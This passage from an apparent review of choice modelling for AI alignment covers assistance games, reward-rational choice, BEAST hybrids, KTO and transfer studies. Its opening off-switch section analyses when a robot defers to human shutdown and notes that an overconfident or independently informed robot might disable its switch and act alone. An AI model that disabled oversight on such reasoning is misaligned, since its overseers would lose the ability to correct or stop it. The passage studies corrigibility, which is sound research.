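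In the game, the robot moves first. It can act without waiting for the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her response. If it waits, she can switch it off or let it go ahead. She knows the action's utility to her, U, but the robot does not.

| Robot's move | Payoff if she presses the switch | Payoff if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the action and wait | 0 | U |
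| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person presses the switch only if U is negative. With the numbers from the desk, acting at once is worth −2, switching off 0, and waiting 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is worth one more than asking was, because in this game it costs nothing. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

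Δ = min{ Pr(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is the benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Here they are 6 and 8, so Δ is 6. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The theorem is a case of a general result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. In this case, the person's decision whether to switch the robot off gives it information about U.

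This result depends on several assumptions. The robot has to be uncertain about what she wants, and its incentive to wait weakens as its confidence grows. If it is 99% sure that she wants the papers gone, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. The theorem still holds, but if waiting reduced the payoff by even 1, the robot would do better to act without her. If its prior gives no probability to the action being bad, the robot has no incentive to wait, even if the action is in fact bad.

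The person's decision also has to depend on what the action is worth to her. If she decided by coin toss whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth −1 and the robot would switch itself off. If she chooses correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 14q − 8, which is positive only when q is above about 0.57. A robot that is already certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses if she might press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off.

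For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the balance exactly:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain or when her judgement is better. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she intervened at random.

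In the game, the person is also the only source of information about U. A robot that could learn about U elsewhere might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't secure deference just by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot is of little use. In the team's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

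### Reading many kinds of behaviour

Pressing a switch is one of many things a person does that reveal what she wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret a wide range of them with one formula. A designer first specifies the options the person was choosing from, even if nobody showed her a list. The designer then specifies which robot behaviour each option stands for, a step called grounding. The person picks an option c by the Boltzmann rule:

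P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / [sum of exp(β · r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′]

ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for, r is the reward function, and β measures how reliably she picks better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random. Bayes' rule then converts her choice into new probabilities for the candidate reward functions. The table gives eight of the signals that the paper covers.

| Signal | Options | What an option stands for |
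|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Everything she could have demonstrated | That behaviour |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Physical push | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any behaviour that fits it, all equally likely |
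| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |
| State of a room | States people could have left it in | The past behaviour that would have produced that state |
| Hand-written reward function | Functions a designer could have written | What the robot does in training under that function |

Suppose a robot is crossing a rug and gives equal probability to two reward functions. Crossing is worth 2 under the first and −2 under the second, and stopping is worth 0 under both. With β = 1, the owner presses the off switch with probability 0.12 under the first and 0.88 under the second. If she presses it, the robot's probability that she wants it off the rug rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A second, equally strong signal that she wants it off, such as an instruction, raises the probability to 0.98. Combining the signals this way is valid only if they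 are independent given the reward function.

Listing the options a person had matters most where a literal reading fails. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Punishment often means that the robot did worse than the person expected, not that its behaviour was bad in itself. A clean carpet next to a worn path is evidence that people avoid walking on the carpet, even though the robot never saw them avoid it.

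RLHF, with its Bradley–Terry model, uses only the first row of the table. Defenders of theory can argue that learning from comparisons alone wastes most of the available evidence. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, a robot learned most from demonstrations at first and from comparisons later, once it knew roughly what the person wanted. The formula can be used to calculate which question to ask next.

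It does not supply the options or their meaning. The method of Peng and colleagues misses chatbot users who leave without replying, but leaving is also a choice. A designer could learn from it if they knew what it meant, which is hard to tell because satisfied users leave too. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about unseen options can make the inference worse, and that a robot with a wrong model of the human might end up with a worse reward function than one written by hand.

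### Learning from few choices

A theory also reduces the number of choices needed to train a system. Once an observer knows that the traveller's utility is 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam, expected utility theory determines her preference between any two lotteries over those cities. She should prefer an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam to a guaranteed trip to Bangkok, but she should choose Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is only 70%. A network with no theory built in would have to learn this pattern from many choices.

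Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, consider generalization to new situations the theory's main strength for engineers. To predict what a rational person will do in a new situation, one needs only the utilities of the outcomes. Lists of human biases are harder to apply, because it is hard to know which bias will dominate in an unfamiliar situation.

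They also report direct evidence that theory helps when data are scarce. In a 2015 competition, entrants saw people's choices in 90 pairs of gambles and had to predict choices in other pairs. Models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. But the winner, BEAST, is not based on expected utility. Ho and Griffiths also say outright that the assumption of human rationality is false. The competition supports building in some theory of choice when data are scarce, but it gives no particular support to the theory the Berkeley group uses.

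### Proving things in advance

An explicit model also lets researchers prove things about a machine's behaviour before anyone builds it. Rohin Shah and colleagues proved one important result about assistance games in 2020, according to Laidlaw and colleagues. Once a designer fixes the person's policy, finding the machine's best policy reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole state of the world.

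The construction moves θ into the hidden part of the state, where it never changes. At each step, the fixed human model gives the probability that a person with that θ takes each action, and her action becomes part of how the world responds to the machine. The robot at the desk faces a very small POMDP of this kind, in which the hidden state is whether the owner wants the papers and the human model is that she answers truthfully. Although the construction treats her as part of the world, her actions still depend on θ and so carry information about it.

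The theorem lets designers use existing methods for such problems, and it combines learning and acting in one calculation. A system that first learns a reward function and then acts on it has to decide what to learn before it knows which decisions will come up. An assistant that does both together can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions. For example, a robot sent for milk has no reason to ask which shop its owner prefers if only one is open. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) claims the same advantage for its own method.

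The 2016 paper had already proved a related result for when the designer chooses both policies. That problem also reduces to a POMDP, and the machine needs to keep track of only its current probabilities for θ. The reduction assumes that someone can program the person too, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called clearly infeasible, though they thought it might help in training people to teach.

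*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play a game repeatedly while the person's wants may change from round to round. It gives efficient learning rules for both players that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Exact solutions are infeasible to compute for most games of realistic size, so the approach relies heavily on approximations.

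Theory can also expose a design fault before deployment. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, only a block at the side makes sense for the first shape, while a block at the side and a block on top are equally good for the second. The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so it assumes the person builds as if she were alone. If it gives the first shape a prior probability of b and she places a block at the side, that probability rises to at most 2b / (1 + b), however rational the robot assumes she is. A prior of 0.25 therefore rises to at most 0.4, and the robot completes the second shape. If she places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the second shape. If she wants the first shape, nothing she can do at that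 point will stop the robot from building the second.

The remedy also follows from the model. If the robot assumes she chooses her moves partly to inform it, it will expect her to signal the second shape with a block on top, the one move that fits no other goal, so it can take a block at the side to mean the first shape. For a class of games that includes this one, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the person's goal in a single step. With a trained reward network, a developer would probably have to find a fault like this by testing.

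Proofs of this kind apply to people who behave as the human model assumes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated different kinds of people who were still learning what they liked. Assistance improved results for most kinds, but an assistant that ignored their learning could leave them worse off than no assistant.

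## The case for combining theory with large models

A theory of choice can get many details wrong and still be closer to the truth than a network that hasn't been trained on any choices. Some researchers therefore start with a theory and use human data to correct it. They give the theory's predictions to a flexible model as inputs, pretrain a network on choices that the theory generates, or build the theory into the training. A learned human model can also replace the assumed one in an assistance game. The most thorough tests of these hybrids concern choices between gambles, and most of those tests use BEAST.

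### How BEAST predicts a choice

BEAST predicts what share of people will choose each of two gambles by simulating a crowd. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, the model draws 4,000 artificial agents with different settings. An agent chooses gamble A over gamble B if

[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the agent's best estimate of a gamble's expected payoff, which is exact when the probabilities are stated. ST is the average of a few payoffs that the agent imagines, and e is random noise. Each imagined payoff comes from one of four "sampling tools":

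- a draw from the gamble's true probabilities
- a draw that treats all outcomes as equally likely
- a draw in which only the sign of the payoff counts, so that all gains are alike and all losses are alike
- the worst outcome, which the agent assumes only under certain conditions

*How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the published settings. An agent imagines one to three payoffs, and its noise has a standard deviation between 0 and 7 payoff units.

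In the hundred-dollar gamble, both options have an expected payoff of zero, so the first bracket is zero. Suppose an agent imagines a win and a loss from unbiased draws, and a second loss from the pessimistic tool. These payoffs average about −$33, and noise of this size will almost never overturn that, so the agent takes the sure $0. The other three tools treat wins and losses evenly, so without the pessimistic tool about half the agents would gamble. BEAST therefore reproduces the refusal without prospect theory's steeper curve for losses or its curve for probabilities.

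### Theory as an input

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, describe a competition that some of them organised in 2018. In the experiments used for the competition, participants chose between two gambles 25 times in a row, and from the sixth choice on they saw what both options had paid. Entrants received data on 210 such tasks and had to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. Entrants submitted working code before the organisers released the new tasks, so nobody could tune a model to the test.

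Twenty teams submitted a model in time. The organisers ranked the entries by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual share of people choosing an option. A model's equivalent number of observations is a more intuitive measure of accuracy. It is the number of people a researcher would have to test on a task for their average choice to predict other people's choices as accurately as the model does. The winner, BEAST-GB, had an equivalent number of 23.7. A purely behavioural model, a small modification of BEAST, came second with 22.7. The only entry without any behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2.

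These figures support using theory more strongly than they support combining it with machine learning. Machine learning added the equivalent of one observation to the best behavioural entry, while the theory-free entry was 8.5 observations behind the winner. But one entry is weak evidence of what theory-free models can do, and the other entrants avoided them, perhaps because the organisers had already published two baselines built on BEAST.

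The winning team, which included Bourgin, Griffiths and Russell, used gradient boosting. This algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the trees before it. The competition model had 978 trees, and none of them asked more than three questions in a row. Besides the payoffs and probabilities, the trees could ask about:

- simple comparisons that need no theory, such as the difference between the expected payoffs
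- twelve quantities based on BEAST's assumptions, such as how much more often one gamble pays better than the other
- BEAST's own prediction for the task

Plonsky and colleagues measure how much room for improvement a model leaves by its "completeness", a scale on which random guessing scores 0% and a perfect model, whose only error comes from the limited number of participants, scores 100%. BEAST-GB scored 92.6%. When they removed BEAST's prediction and retrained the model, its squared error more than doubled and its completeness fell to 82.8%. When they instead removed the twelve theory-based quantities, the error rose by 18%. Removing the simple comparisons made very little difference.

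Plonsky and colleagues tried replacing BEAST with four other theories on the tasks that classical theories were built for, with stated probabilities and no feedback. The hybrid was 90% complete with BEAST's prediction as an input and 67% complete with that of the next best theory, a version of prospect theory, even though the team had fitted prospect theory to these data and had not refitted BEAST. None of the alternatives was a plain expected utility model. The team suspects that BEAST did better because its developers designed it to predict a wide range of tasks. Researchers developed classical theories from narrow sets of problems, chosen to show the clearest departures from rationality.

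### When the theory predicts badly

A hybrid might predict well only because the theory it builds on already does. Plonsky and colleagues therefore also tested BEAST-GB on 15 experiments where BEAST fails, which He, Analytis and Bhatia had assembled to compare 53 behavioural models. The gambles had at most two outcomes, and people got no feedback. BEAST was only 36% complete on these experiments, while the best behavioural model, a version of prospect theory, was 93.8% complete. BEAST-GB was 94.8% complete, a small but statistically significant improvement.

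The hybrid could use such a poor prediction because BEAST still got the order of the tasks largely right. In the 15 experiments, the rank correlation between BEAST's predictions and people's choices was 0.82. Suppose BEAST predicts that 95%, 80% and 60% of people will take the risky option in three tasks, and the true figures are 70%, 60% and 50%. Every prediction is too high, but the order is right, and a boosting algorithm can learn the correction from data. Much of BEAST's error came from the large weight it gives to expected payoffs, which many of these participants mostly ignored.

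The ranking of theories depends on the experiments. Agassi and Plonsky note that large comparisons have produced conflicting results, with prospect theory best in the study by He and colleagues and variants of BEAST best in two prediction competitions. This favors hybrids, because a designer who hard-codes one theory has to know in advance which kind of situation the system will face.

The hybrid also carried over to new experiments. When the team trained it on 14 of the 15 experiments and tested it on the remaining one, its completeness averaged 85.3%. Some tasks appeared in more than one experiment, so the team could also predict choices using the share of people who had chosen each option when other researchers ran the same task. The hybrid's error was 10% lower than this forecast's, because it captured general patterns in choice, while the observed shares also reflected chance and the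 peculiarities of each experiment.

In the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) add that the hybrid helped them improve the behavioural theory. Theory can therefore guide the learner, and theorists can use the learner's corrections to find where the theory may need revision.

### Theory as a prior

BEAST-GB needs an expert to break a theory into useful quantities, which takes effort and can be done in more than one way. Bourgin and colleagues avoid this by turning the theory into data. Their method has three steps:

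1. Generate a large number of choice problems and let the theory predict what people would do in each. They made about 100,000 problems in the style of the 2015 competition and 85,000 in the style of the 2018 one, and labelled them with BEAST.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce these predictions from nothing but the payoffs, the probabilities and the other details that participants saw.
3. Continue training on the small set of real human choices, in very small steps, so that the network corrects the theory without forgetting it.

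They call the result a cognitive model prior. It is stored in the network's weights, whereas the prior in an assistance game is an explicit list of probabilities. The errors below are mean squared errors, as in the competition.

| Method | 2015 problems | 2018 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of network, human choices only | 0.0739 | not given |
| BEAST (a revised version for 2018) | 0.0099 | 0.0070 |
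| Competition winner | 0.0088 | 0.0057 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST, then on human choices | 0.0053 | 0.0048 |

An error of 0.0739 corresponds to a typical miss of 27 percentage points, and 0.0053 to one of about 7. On the 2018 problems, pretraining and fine-tuning cut BEAST's error by 31%. (The paper's text puts this at 16%, which is the improvement over the competition winner.)

These improvements are less reliable than the winner's own score because the test answers were already public, and researchers who reuse a test set tend to end up with models that fit it by chance. The test sets are also small, with only 30 problems for 2015. Bourgin and colleagues showed the effect of small sets by repeatedly drawing 210 problems from a larger collection, and found that BEAST's measured error varied widely between draws. They had gathered that collection, choices13k, to address this, and it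 contains more than 240,000 judgements on 13,006 problems.

When trained on 1% of the choices13k training data, roughly 100 problems, the pretrained network had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for an identical network without pretraining. Pretraining also made learning faster, which the team had not expected.

### Lotteries described in words

Real choices rarely come with stated probabilities. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) had a language model rewrite numerical gambles as short descriptions without numbers, then had about 31 people choose in each of 1,000 tasks. In one task, option A paid 1 for certain, and option B paid 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. B always pays more, so anyone who sees the numbers should choose it. But participants read only that A was consistent but offered no high rewards, and that B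 suited people who like the excitement of a larger gain, so a careful person could reasonably choose A.

The most accurate models were versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on 900 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. Marantz and Plonsky tried several ways of adding BEAST:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on the described lotteries | 0.0121 |
| The same, with human choices between numerical gambles added | 0.0110 |
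| The same, with 20,000 BEAST-labelled numerical gambles added instead | 0.0123 |
| A language model answering as a participant, no further guidance | 0.0170 |
| The same, playing "personalities" based on BEAST's assumptions | 0.0220 |
| A model using only BEAST-style quantities that a language model inferred from the text | 0.0395 |

The difference between 0.0121 and 0.0123 is too small to mean much on 100 test tasks, but none of the three uses of BEAST helped. The second and third rows both added numerical gambles, so the change of format can't explain why only one of them improved the predictions. Fewer than a thousand problems with real human choices helped more than 20,000 with BEAST's predictions. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about how people decide, so it may not need the rough approximation of human choice that BEAST gives an untrained network.

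On numerical gambles the order was reversed, with an error of about 0.009 for BEAST-GB and 0.0104 for a fine-tuned GPT-4o. BEAST takes payoffs and probabilities as input, and a description contains neither. Marantz and Plonsky caution that their methods for extracting BEAST's ideas from text may have missed important parts of the theory, and that another theory might do better. Still, the result suggests that the success of such hybrids may not carry over to chatbots, because a user comparing two answers is much more like someone reading a description than someone facing a numerical gamble.

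### Prospect theory in the training objective

In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues applied a theory of choice to language-model training in a method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO can learn from single answers marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without needing pairs of answers. Like direct preference optimisation (DPO), an earlier method that learns from pairs, it adjusts the language model without training a separate reward model.

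KTO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began:

s = log(probability now / probability at the start)

It then converts the score into a value that training tries to raise:

- for a good answer: value = λ₁ · σ(β(s − z))
- for a bad answer: value = λ₂ · σ(β(z − s))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The reference point, z, estimates how far the model has moved overall from its starting version, and corresponds to a person's present position in prospect theory. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much good and bad answers count, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. With λ₁ and β both equal to 1, a good answer at the reference point has a value of 0.5. The value rises to 0.88 two points above the reference point and 0.98 four points above it, so the second two points add much less than the first two. Prospect theory's curve for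 gains flattens in the same way.

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the penalty for a misjudged pair keeps growing as the model's error grows, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect on training. KTO's penalty flattens toward a ceiling, so examples that the model gets badly wrong have little influence. This protects the model against mistaken labels but can also make it ignore difficult examples with correct ones.

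In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed training on preference pairs. This is a good result for a method that uses a weaker and cheaper signal, but it is only indirect evidence for prospect theory. KTO leaves out the theory's probability weighting. Its recommended weights give good answers at least as much total influence as bad ones, so in ordinary use it also lacks loss aversion, the theory's best-known feature. Ethayarajh's team took the shape of the value curve from experiments with money and judged it by the language models it produced. They did not measure whether users value chatbot answers that way. They also concluded that no single loss function in this family is best for every purpose.

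In 2025, Ethayarajh and two co-authors returned to the missing part of the theory with a method called Humanline. Developers had noticed that training on fresh answers from the current model usually works better than training on a fixed collection. Drawing on prospect theory, the team proposed that people judge a system by their distorted sense of what it is likely to produce, and that fresh answers come closer to that impression. Humanline builds this distortion into KTO, DPO and similar methods. In the team's experiments, models trained this way on a fixed collection could match models trained on fresh answers. As with KTO, better performance shows that the change to the training is useful, but a different explanation of why it works could still be correct.

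### An ideal assistant as teacher

Linlu Qiu and colleagues use the other kind of theory, in which a rational observer works out what someone wants. In their 2025 paper *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, sees which one the user prefers, and tries again with three new flights. The user has a hidden utility function that gives fixed weights to features such as price and number of stops. Ordinary language models improved little after the first round and made little use of what each further choice revealed.

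For this small world, a programmer can write an ideal assistant. It starts with equal probabilities for all possible utility functions, updates them by Bayes' rule after every choice, and recommends the flight they favour. Suppose every user wants either the cheapest flight, the shortest flight, or the latest departure. If the user picks a flight that is short and late but expensive, the assistant rules out the first preference and gives the other two a probability of one half each. Its next recommendation will be a sensible guess, though it may still be wrong.

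Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to imitate this ideal assistant, including its wrong guesses. For comparison, they trained other models to imitate an all-knowing teacher, which always recommended the flight the user would prefer. Imitating the assistant worked better. The teacher's early answers depend on information the student doesn't have, so the student can't learn from them how to reason from evidence to a conclusion. Models fine-tuned only on flights also got better at recommending hotels and products in an online shop.

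This transfer is the strongest point in the method's favour. Exact Bayesian calculation requires a complete list of possible utility functions, which nobody has for real shopping. A language model that has learned to update can do so without such a list. But the simulated users in the main experiments chose exactly as their utility functions required, so the method teaches a model how to learn from consistent people. The trained model will probably also adopt any other assumptions the ideal assistant makes about users.

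### Axioms for how people compare options

In a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Cyrus Cousins and colleagues leave more of the theory unspecified. They ask how a person decides which of two patients, each described by a few features, should receive a kidney. The usual approach gives each patient a total score and enters the difference between the scores into the Bradley–Terry model. Psychologists have found that people often simplify the information first, for example by ignoring small differences.

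The paper uses axioms to define a class of models in which the person processes and compares the patients one feature at a time and then combines the results by a fixed rule. In simplified form:

P(a over b) = σ(c₁(a₁, b₁) + c₂(a₂, b₂) + …)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and the function c₁ measures how much that comparison favours patient a. The data determine the shape of each function. One person's c₁ might be large for one child versus none and negligible for four versus three, while another person's might depend only on which patient has more children.

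These models predicted people's decisions at least as accurately as earlier ones. They are also easy to inspect, so a participant who sees her own function could object that she never meant to disregard the fourth child. She could not check BEAST-GB's 978 trees in this way. However, somebody has to name the features beforehand, which is manageable for kidney patients and much harder for essays.

### Whether theory still helps when data are plentiful

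Sutton would expect the benefit of all these theories to disappear as data accumulate. The first large test mostly supports this. On choices13k, a network with the prior of Bourgin and colleagues had a lower error than one without it, by 0.0009 when trained on a quarter of the data, 0.0003 on half, and 0.0002 on three quarters. When trained on all the data, the two networks had nearly equal errors, 0.00945 and 0.00947. A 2021 study of the same dataset also found that networks without any theory predict well given enough examples.

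Plonsky and colleagues reached a different conclusion with BEAST-GB, on the 9,831 choices13k problems that had feedback and stated probabilities. Trained on 176 of them, it was slightly more accurate than one of the best networks from the 2021 study trained on about 9,000. With all the data, its error was 0.00842 against the network's 0.0113. They then removed the theory piece by piece:

| Version of BEAST-GB, trained on all the data | Error |
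|---|---|
| Complete | 0.00842 |
| Without BEAST's prediction | 0.00856 |
| Without the theory-based quantities | 0.00877 |
| Without either | 0.00915 |

Only the second removal made a significant difference. The researchers infer that even this collection is too small for an algorithm to discover all of BEAST's insights by itself.

The same results show that the theory's contribution was real but small. The version without BEAST still beat the network by a wide margin. Only about a quarter of the hybrid's total advantage of 0.0029 depended on the material from BEAST, and the rest came from the boosting algorithm and simple comparisons such as the difference in expected payoff. Removing the BEAST material raised the error by 9%, although most of the remaining error at this level is sampling error, which no model could remove.

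Both teams found by far the largest benefit where data are scarce, which is common. Plonsky and colleagues give the example of an organisation that can try out only a few versions of a new incentive scheme before choosing one. Similarly, a system that serves one person will have seen few of that person's choices, even if it has data on millions of other people.

The 2018 competition had a second track on this problem. Entrants had to predict how each of 30 people would choose in five tasks, given the same person's choices in 25 other tasks and other people's choices in the five. The organisers' simplest baseline predicted that everyone would behave like the average participant. They tried to improve on it with statistical learning and with ideas from BEAST, but found it surprisingly hard to do much better. Twelve teams submitted predictions, and none beat this baseline.

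## Which approach predicts human choices better

One way to test a theory of choice is to drop its assumptions one at a time and measure how much the predictions improve. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues did this in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), with the 9,831 choices13k problems that have feedback and stated probabilities. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 problems. Participants received a bonus based on one of their choices.

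### Dropping the assumptions of expected utility

Economists who test expected utility usually pick a formula for the utility function and fit one or two numbers in it, so a bad prediction may come from the formula rather than the theory. Peterson and colleagues instead used a small neural network to learn the function. They kept the rest of the theory and used the Boltzmann rule to turn expected utilities into choices. For prospect theory, they also learned the curve that describes how people distort probabilities.

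The next two models make fewer assumptions. A "value-based" network may combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, so it can violate the independence axiom, but it must value each gamble separately. An unconstrained network takes both gambles as input and returns a probability, so it can also violate transitivity. The accuracy in the table is the share of problems in which a model predicts the gamble most people choose.

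| Model | What determines the value of a gamble | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Learned utilities, true probabilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Learned utilities, learned distortion of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Value-based network | Any function of that gamble | not given |
| Unconstrained network | No separate values, any function of both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions and two probability curves, blended to suit the problem | 84.15% |

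On 1,000 new problems, expected utility would predict the more popular gamble in about 814 and the unconstrained network in about 848. Expected utility does fairly well for a theory that psychologists have criticised for decades, at least when its utility function is learned from data. But counting correct predictions treats a 51% majority like a 95% one. The team mainly used squared error, which also penalises a model for getting the size of the majority wrong. Measured by squared error, the largest improvement came from the last step, which allowed the value of one gamble to depend on the other.

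For example, a prize of $20 might seem large next to a gamble that pays at most $10, and small next to one that could pay $100. Further tests suggested that people make comparisons of this kind. Predictions hardly improved when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but they improved markedly when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles. Letting the weight of a probability depend on the other probabilities improved them only a little more.

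### More data change the ranking

On datasets as small as those in earlier experiments, theories written by people tended to beat the networks, and BEAST beat every other model. The ranking reversed as the training set grew. The learned utility function predicted choices better than all the published formulas once it was trained on about a quarter of the data, or some 2,250 problems. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, adjusts probabilities according to how the outcomes rank. It predicted better than the original on small samples, which may explain its popularity, but slightly worse on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suspect that psychologists' theories are simple partly because their datasets were too small to support anything more complex.

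The team then used the unconstrained network to improve the theory. They looked for problems on which it did much better than the classical models, and found two main kinds. In the first, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. In the second, people had to choose between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

This led to the mixture of theories in the last row of the table. The model has one utility function that treats gains and losses alike and another that shows loss aversion. It also has one curve that leaves probabilities unchanged and another that overweights small ones. Two networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend these components. If one gamble is plainly worse than the other, the model skips this calculation and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one.

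The mixture closed about 80% of the gap in accuracy between expected utility and the unconstrained network. Its squared error was slightly lower than the network's, and it needed less data. Most of what the network learned therefore seems to be when people behave as each classical theory describes. This is good evidence that the theories contain something true, but it gives less support to the usual practice of choosing one theory and using it everywhere. No theorist had worked out the rule for switching between them without thousands of problems. The result also complicates efforts to recover one utility function from a person's choices, because the function that fits best changes with the options on offer.

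Peterson and colleagues used the unconstrained network's accuracy to estimate how well any theory could predict choices. That estimate was too low, because the hybrid built on BEAST later beat one of their best networks on these problems. The mixture also predicted individuals' choices better than the best published form of prospect theory, with an error of 0.058 against 0.063 after the team adjusted both models to each participant.

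### New participants and new gambles

All of these models were tested on new problems from the same experiment as their training data. In 2024, another group of researchers tested whether such networks also predict choices in a different experiment. They compared choices13k, whose participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, with the 2015 competition data, which came from students in Israeli laboratories. A network pretrained on BEAST and then trained on the laboratory data had an error of 0.0053 on laboratory test problems and 0.0277 on choices13k. Networks trained on choices13k predicted the students' choices less well than a random forest, an older algorithm that averages many decision trees. The random forest's inputs included quantities from psychological theory.

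The two groups of participants differed most on problems where one gamble was clearly better. One gamble "stochastically dominates" another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible payoff and a better chance of reaching some, so anyone who wants money has no obvious reason to refuse it. In nearly all such problems, between 84% and 100% of the students took the better gamble. Among online participants, the range was 62% to 97%.

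The researchers suspected that online choices were noisier than those made in the laboratory. They took the network trained on laboratory data and added a simple theory of noise, in which some participants guess and the rest choose less consistently than the students in the laboratory. The best fit had 27.6% of participants guessing and multiplied everyone else's log-odds by 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose the better gamble, scaling the log-odds lowers this to 86%, and including the guessers lowers it to 76%. On the choices13k training problems, the two adjustments cut the error from 0.0269 to 0.0149, which closed more than half of the gap to networks trained on that dataset. No other model trained on the laboratory data did as well. However, the researchers estimated both adjustments from choices13k, so the adjusted model did not rely on laboratory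 data alone.

This weakens the case for data at scale, because a network trained on many choices learns whatever produced them, including inattention, and learning this raises its score on a test set from the same source. More choices from the same workers would only make it better at predicting their guesses. The mixture of theories may have the same problem, since it assumes that a fixed share of people choose a plainly worse gamble, which could describe tired online workers better than people in general. The laboratory data are not a perfect standard either, because students in laboratories also ignore instructions at times.

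Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) studied transfer more systematically in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They predicted people's certainty equivalents for lotteries. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person considers exactly as good as the lottery, so someone who would pay at most $5 to avoid the hundred-dollar gamble has a certainty equivalent of −$5 for it. The team treated each group of experimental subjects as a separate domain, trained a model on some domains, tested it on another, and repeated this for many combinations. They used the errors to calculate a range likely to contain the model's error in a new domain. The range is valid if the new domain is similar in kind to those already collected, and the team also gives methods for domains that differ.

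"The Transfer Performance of Economic Models" compares expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with two "black box" algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression. The black boxes predicted better when trained and tested on the same domain. In a new domain, the models' error ranges overlapped, but the black boxes' ranges were wider and included much larger errors. The economic models are therefore a better choice for avoiding very bad predictions in an unfamiliar setting.

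To test whether the flexible algorithms had learned peculiarities of the people they were trained on, Andrews and colleagues restricted the comparison to samples that used the same lotteries. The economic models' advantage almost disappeared, and it grew when the training and test domains had no lotteries in common. So the algorithms predicted the choices of new people about as well as the economic models did, but did worse on new lotteries. A random forest, for example, has trouble with new lotteries because its predictions are averages of answers in its training data. If it was trained only on lotteries with prizes up to $100, it can't predict a certainty equivalent of $400 for a lottery with a prize of $1,000. A fitted utility function still gives an answer for the larger prize, and often a sensible one.

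The two transfer studies involved different problems. With choices13k, people responded differently to similar gambles, and a theory of noise helped predict their choices. A theory of value helped in the study by Andrews and colleagues, where the gambles themselves changed. An AI system faces this second problem if it has learned a user's tastes from small purchases and must then advise on a mortgage.

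### Games against another person

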